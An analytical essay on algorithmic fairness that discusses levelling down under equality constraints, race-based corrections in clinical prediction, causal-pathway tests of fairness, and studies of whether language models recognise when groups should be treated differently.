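Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that making the better-served group worse off is a natural result of how researchers choose models. A rule such as "equal sensitivity" does not specify whether both groups should be at 80%, 70% or zero. Developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, which is often one that lowers performance for the better-served group.

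Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult income data, with small changes. Under all three fairness criteria they tried, the toolkit narrowed the gap between groups partly by helping the worse-off group and partly by harming the other. This harm is easy to miss because developers tend to report the difference between groups without each group's own figure. They also cite work by Zietlow and others on image models, in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate of every group.

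They propose setting a minimum for each group instead of requiring equality. If the hospital had to find at least 75% of sick people in each group, it would flag another 100 people in group 2, of whom 10 would be sick and 90 would be false alarms. Group 1 would keep its 80%. Whether one more diagnosis justifies nine false alarms depends on the disease, but the hospital would at least have to consider that tradeoff.

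### What people think of such gaps

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people to rate the fairness of imaginary cancer detection systems. A typical question said that a model trained only on "Race A" was 88% accurate and a model trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three final systems from 1 to 7:

- 88% accuracy for both groups
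- 83% accuracy for both groups
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the groups equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, the unequal system got the highest average rating. This preference was clearest when the group with the higher accuracy had less training data, which suggests that the task was easier for that group. When that group had much more data, the ratings did not differ significantly.

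Oddly, people rated the unequal system above one with 88% accuracy for both groups, which is better for Race B and no worse for Race A, though the difference in ratings was not clearly significant. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each system against the accuracies they had just read. Some may also have doubted that 88% for both groups was possible.

The study provides little evidence about what patients think. Tong and colleagues recruited mostly through a university's engineering and student mailing lists and data science groups, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. None of the participants had anything at stake. But the study is some evidence that people with technical training care about what causes a gap, not just how large it is.

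### Genuine differences and fair ones

A difference can be genuine and still be unfair to act on. It can also be spurious and do little harm:

| | Acting on it seems fair | Acting on it seems unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine shift | A brain scan model gives older patients higher scores for Alzheimer's disease, which is more common in old age | One group sees doctors late, so a model learns its cancers from large tumours and misses early ones |
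| Spurious shift | A program that sorts celebrity photographs guesses hair colour partly from gender, because its training data contain few blond men | A skin cancer model gives one group low scores because its sick members rarely reached the clinic, and a hospital with equal access then uses it |

Late diagnosis is the hardest of these cases because it can make a model seem to serve a group well. Suppose a model finds 95% of large tumours and 50% of small ones. In a group that sees doctors late, 80 of 100 cancers are large, and the model finds 76 of those and 10 of the 20 small ones, or 86 in total. In a group with good access to care, only 40 of 100 are large, and the model finds 38 of those and 30 of the 60 small ones, or 68 in total.

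A hospital that equalised sensitivity by raising the threshold for the late-diagnosed group would miss more of that group's cancers. If an outreach programme brought its members in as early as everyone else, the model's sensitivity for them would fall from 86% to 68%, just when early detection could help them most. The hospital would learn more by comparing the groups at the same stage of disease.

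### The argument for using a real difference

The case for using a genuine difference is simple:

1. The difference between the groups is real.
2. It will persist where the model is used.
3. Accurate prediction serves the members of each group.
4. The model should therefore use the difference.

Critics of using race in medicine often dispute the first premise. A standard formula for kidney function used to raise Black patients' results by about 16%. The blood test behind it did show an average difference, but the explanation, that Black patients had more muscle, was a conjecture. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. For example, if patients can join a transplant list once their result falls to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would get about 21 and have to wait.

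A common reply is that prediction needs no explanation. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) summarises work by the economist Charles Manski and colleagues, who question whether it matters that race is a social category or that nobody has shown it to cause a disease. A statistical association is indeed enough to predict well within a population, but it may not hold outside that population. The lung formula with race failed for Hispanic Americans because they were not part of the population that supplied the training data. Someone who does not know why a difference exists has little basis for the second premise.

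The second premise can also be true because the model itself keeps the difference going. If low scores mean that fewer people in a group get a scan, doctors will confirm fewer cases there, and the next training set will make the group look healthy. A hospital can guard against this by scanning a random sample of patients with low scores. Without such a check, the fact that the difference persists is weak evidence that the model was right.

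The third premise is the least secure. Pfohl and colleagues note that accurate prediction clearly serves everyone if people at higher risk gain more from treatment and treatment is not scarce. The model also has to predict the right thing. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a program that was meant to find patients with complex needs but measured illness by how much health care they used. Black patients therefore appeared healthier than they were, and some missed out on extra help.

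Lung tests raise a subtler version of this problem. Suppose polluted air in childhood has reduced a group's lung capacity. A formula that accurately predicts the group's average will treat the damage as normal. In an invented example, a man breathes out 3 litres, which is 75% of a norm of 4 litres but 86% of his group's norm of 3.5 litres. A clinic that investigates anyone below 80% would send him home if it used the norm that predicts his group's average more accurately.

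Even when a model predicts the right thing, making it much more accurate can improve health only slightly. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that including race and ethnicity made diabetes predictions considerably more accurate but changed few recommendations. If screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, a patient whose estimate moves from 5% to 8% gets screened either way. A patient whose estimate moves from 1.4% to 1.6% gets a different recommendation, but screening does about as much good as harm when the risk is so close to the threshold. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots and colleagues, 2025) adds that the benefit of including race and ethnicity may be larger when care is scarce and doctors must choose whom to treat.

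Leaving the group out also has drawbacks. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports that, in a study of 477,558 patients, a diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients, and that Asian patients benefited less from it.

Some people object to being judged by a group average even if they gain from it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* also reports a worry that using race in medicine makes a social category look biological. Accuracy measures do not capture these drawbacks, which could easily outweigh the gain in health where it is as small as in diabetes screening.

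On balance, the argument works well for age and Alzheimer's disease but badly for race when race stands in for an unknown cause. Suriyakumar and colleagues sensibly propose including race only when there is evidence that it improves predictions. Hospitals would still record race so that they can check how well the model works for each group.

### Treating as unfair whatever would vanish

*No Fair Lunch* offers a more principled way to decide by applying the persistence criterion to causal pathways, the chains of cause and effect that connect a group to its images or labels. A pathway that would disappear in an unbiased setting is probably unfair, and the model should not use it.

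The choice of fairness metric depends on whether the pathways are fair. If all of them are, the existing data are reliable for evaluation, and a team can compare error rates between groups. If some are unfair, performance on those data can be misleading, and a criterion such as demographic parity may fit better.

Late diagnosis shows how this could do harm if the unbiased setting is only hypothetical. The difference in tumour size would vanish with equal access to care, so the model should ignore it, but ignoring it might serve the late-diagnosed group worse until access improves. The hospital would do better to collect early-stage images from the group, so that the model can recognise the disease at either stage. *No Fair Lunch* itself expresses doubt that anything except better data can fix unfair differences in how a disease looks.

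The test can also fail in the other direction. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers could no longer charge women and men different premiums, although sex helps predict how long people live. Some of that difference would probably remain in an unbiased world, but the court still considered it unfair to charge people for it.

Real data also mix pathways. Women's breast scans may differ from men's because of tissue density, which a model should take into account, and because of referral habits, which it perhaps should not. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) reported no known method for images that could keep the first effect and remove the second. The proposal therefore seems more useful for deciding what a health system should repair than what a model may use.

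### Whether language models recognise relevant differences

Similar choices arise when language models answer questions about groups. The American military draft has historically applied only to men, so a chatbot that always treats the sexes alike will get this fact wrong. Researchers call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for it. Models did poorly in their study and in that of Pan and colleagues (2026).

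Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models may have the ability but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. They used four of the 2025 datasets, each with 1,000 questions where the answer key requires a distinction between groups and 1,000 where it requires equal treatment. One question asks which group, if any, should be the focus of an effort to raise its share of college teachers: Black Americans, white Americans or neither. The answer in the key is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in that job. For sewing machine operators, the answer is neither.

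Two scores summarise the answers:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted ones)

A model that always favoured Black Americans on these questions would score a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Zhang and colleagues have the model first decide whether the situation calls for a distinction, then use that decision to answer the question. Across ten models, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, compared with asking the question directly, telling the model to remove bias from its answer, and showing it worked examples.

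Part of this gain may come from models distinguishing between groups too often. Half the questions call for a distinction, but on the dataset about jobs, eight of the ten models decided that at least 96% of them did. On two of the four datasets, replacing the model's first decision with the correct one hardly changed its final answers, and a deliberately wrong decision sometimes worked just as well. Splitting the task makes models distinguish between groups more often, but there is much less evidence that it helps them do so in the right cases.

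The answer key also combines a fact with a value judgement. Records show whether Black Americans are underrepresented among college teachers, but people disagree about whether colleges should act on it. A model can miss the intended answer because it gets the figures wrong or because it applies a different standard of fairness, and the score is the same in both cases. Testing the fact and the judgement separately could distinguish these causes.
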